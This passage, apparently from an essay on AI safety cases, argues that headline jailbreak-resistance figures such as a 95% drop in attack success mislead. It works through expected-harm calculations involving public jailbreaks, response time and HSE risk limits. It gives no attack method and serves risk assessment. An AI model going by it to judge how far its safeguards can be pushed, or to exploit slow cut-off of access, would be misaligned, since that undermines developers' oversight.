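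A slower response or less confidence in the assumptions would put the assistant over the limit, even if the success rate stayed the same. If the company took a month to cut off access, a public jailbreak would add 0.3 attacks instead of 0.02, and expected harm would rise to about $1.2 million even if every assumption held. If reviewers were only 90% confident in the assumptions, expected harm would be about $1.1 million with the faster response.

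The developer could instead have summarized the same tests as "attack success was reduced by 95%". This is true, but a fall from 2% to 0.1% is also a 95% reduction. An attacker who makes 100 independent tries at a request has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 2%, and a 10% chance if it is 0.1%. The summary also omits who attacked the system and for how long, whether one method could unlock everything, and how quickly the company would respond. Readers can't tell when the result expires or whether anyone has accepted the remaining risk.

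Most importantly, the sentence leaves out how much harm a successful attack does. It would be just as true if each one killed 50 people instead of costing a company $2 million. At 0.31 successful attacks a year, the risk would be about 1,500 times the limit HSE proposed for industrial accidents of that size.
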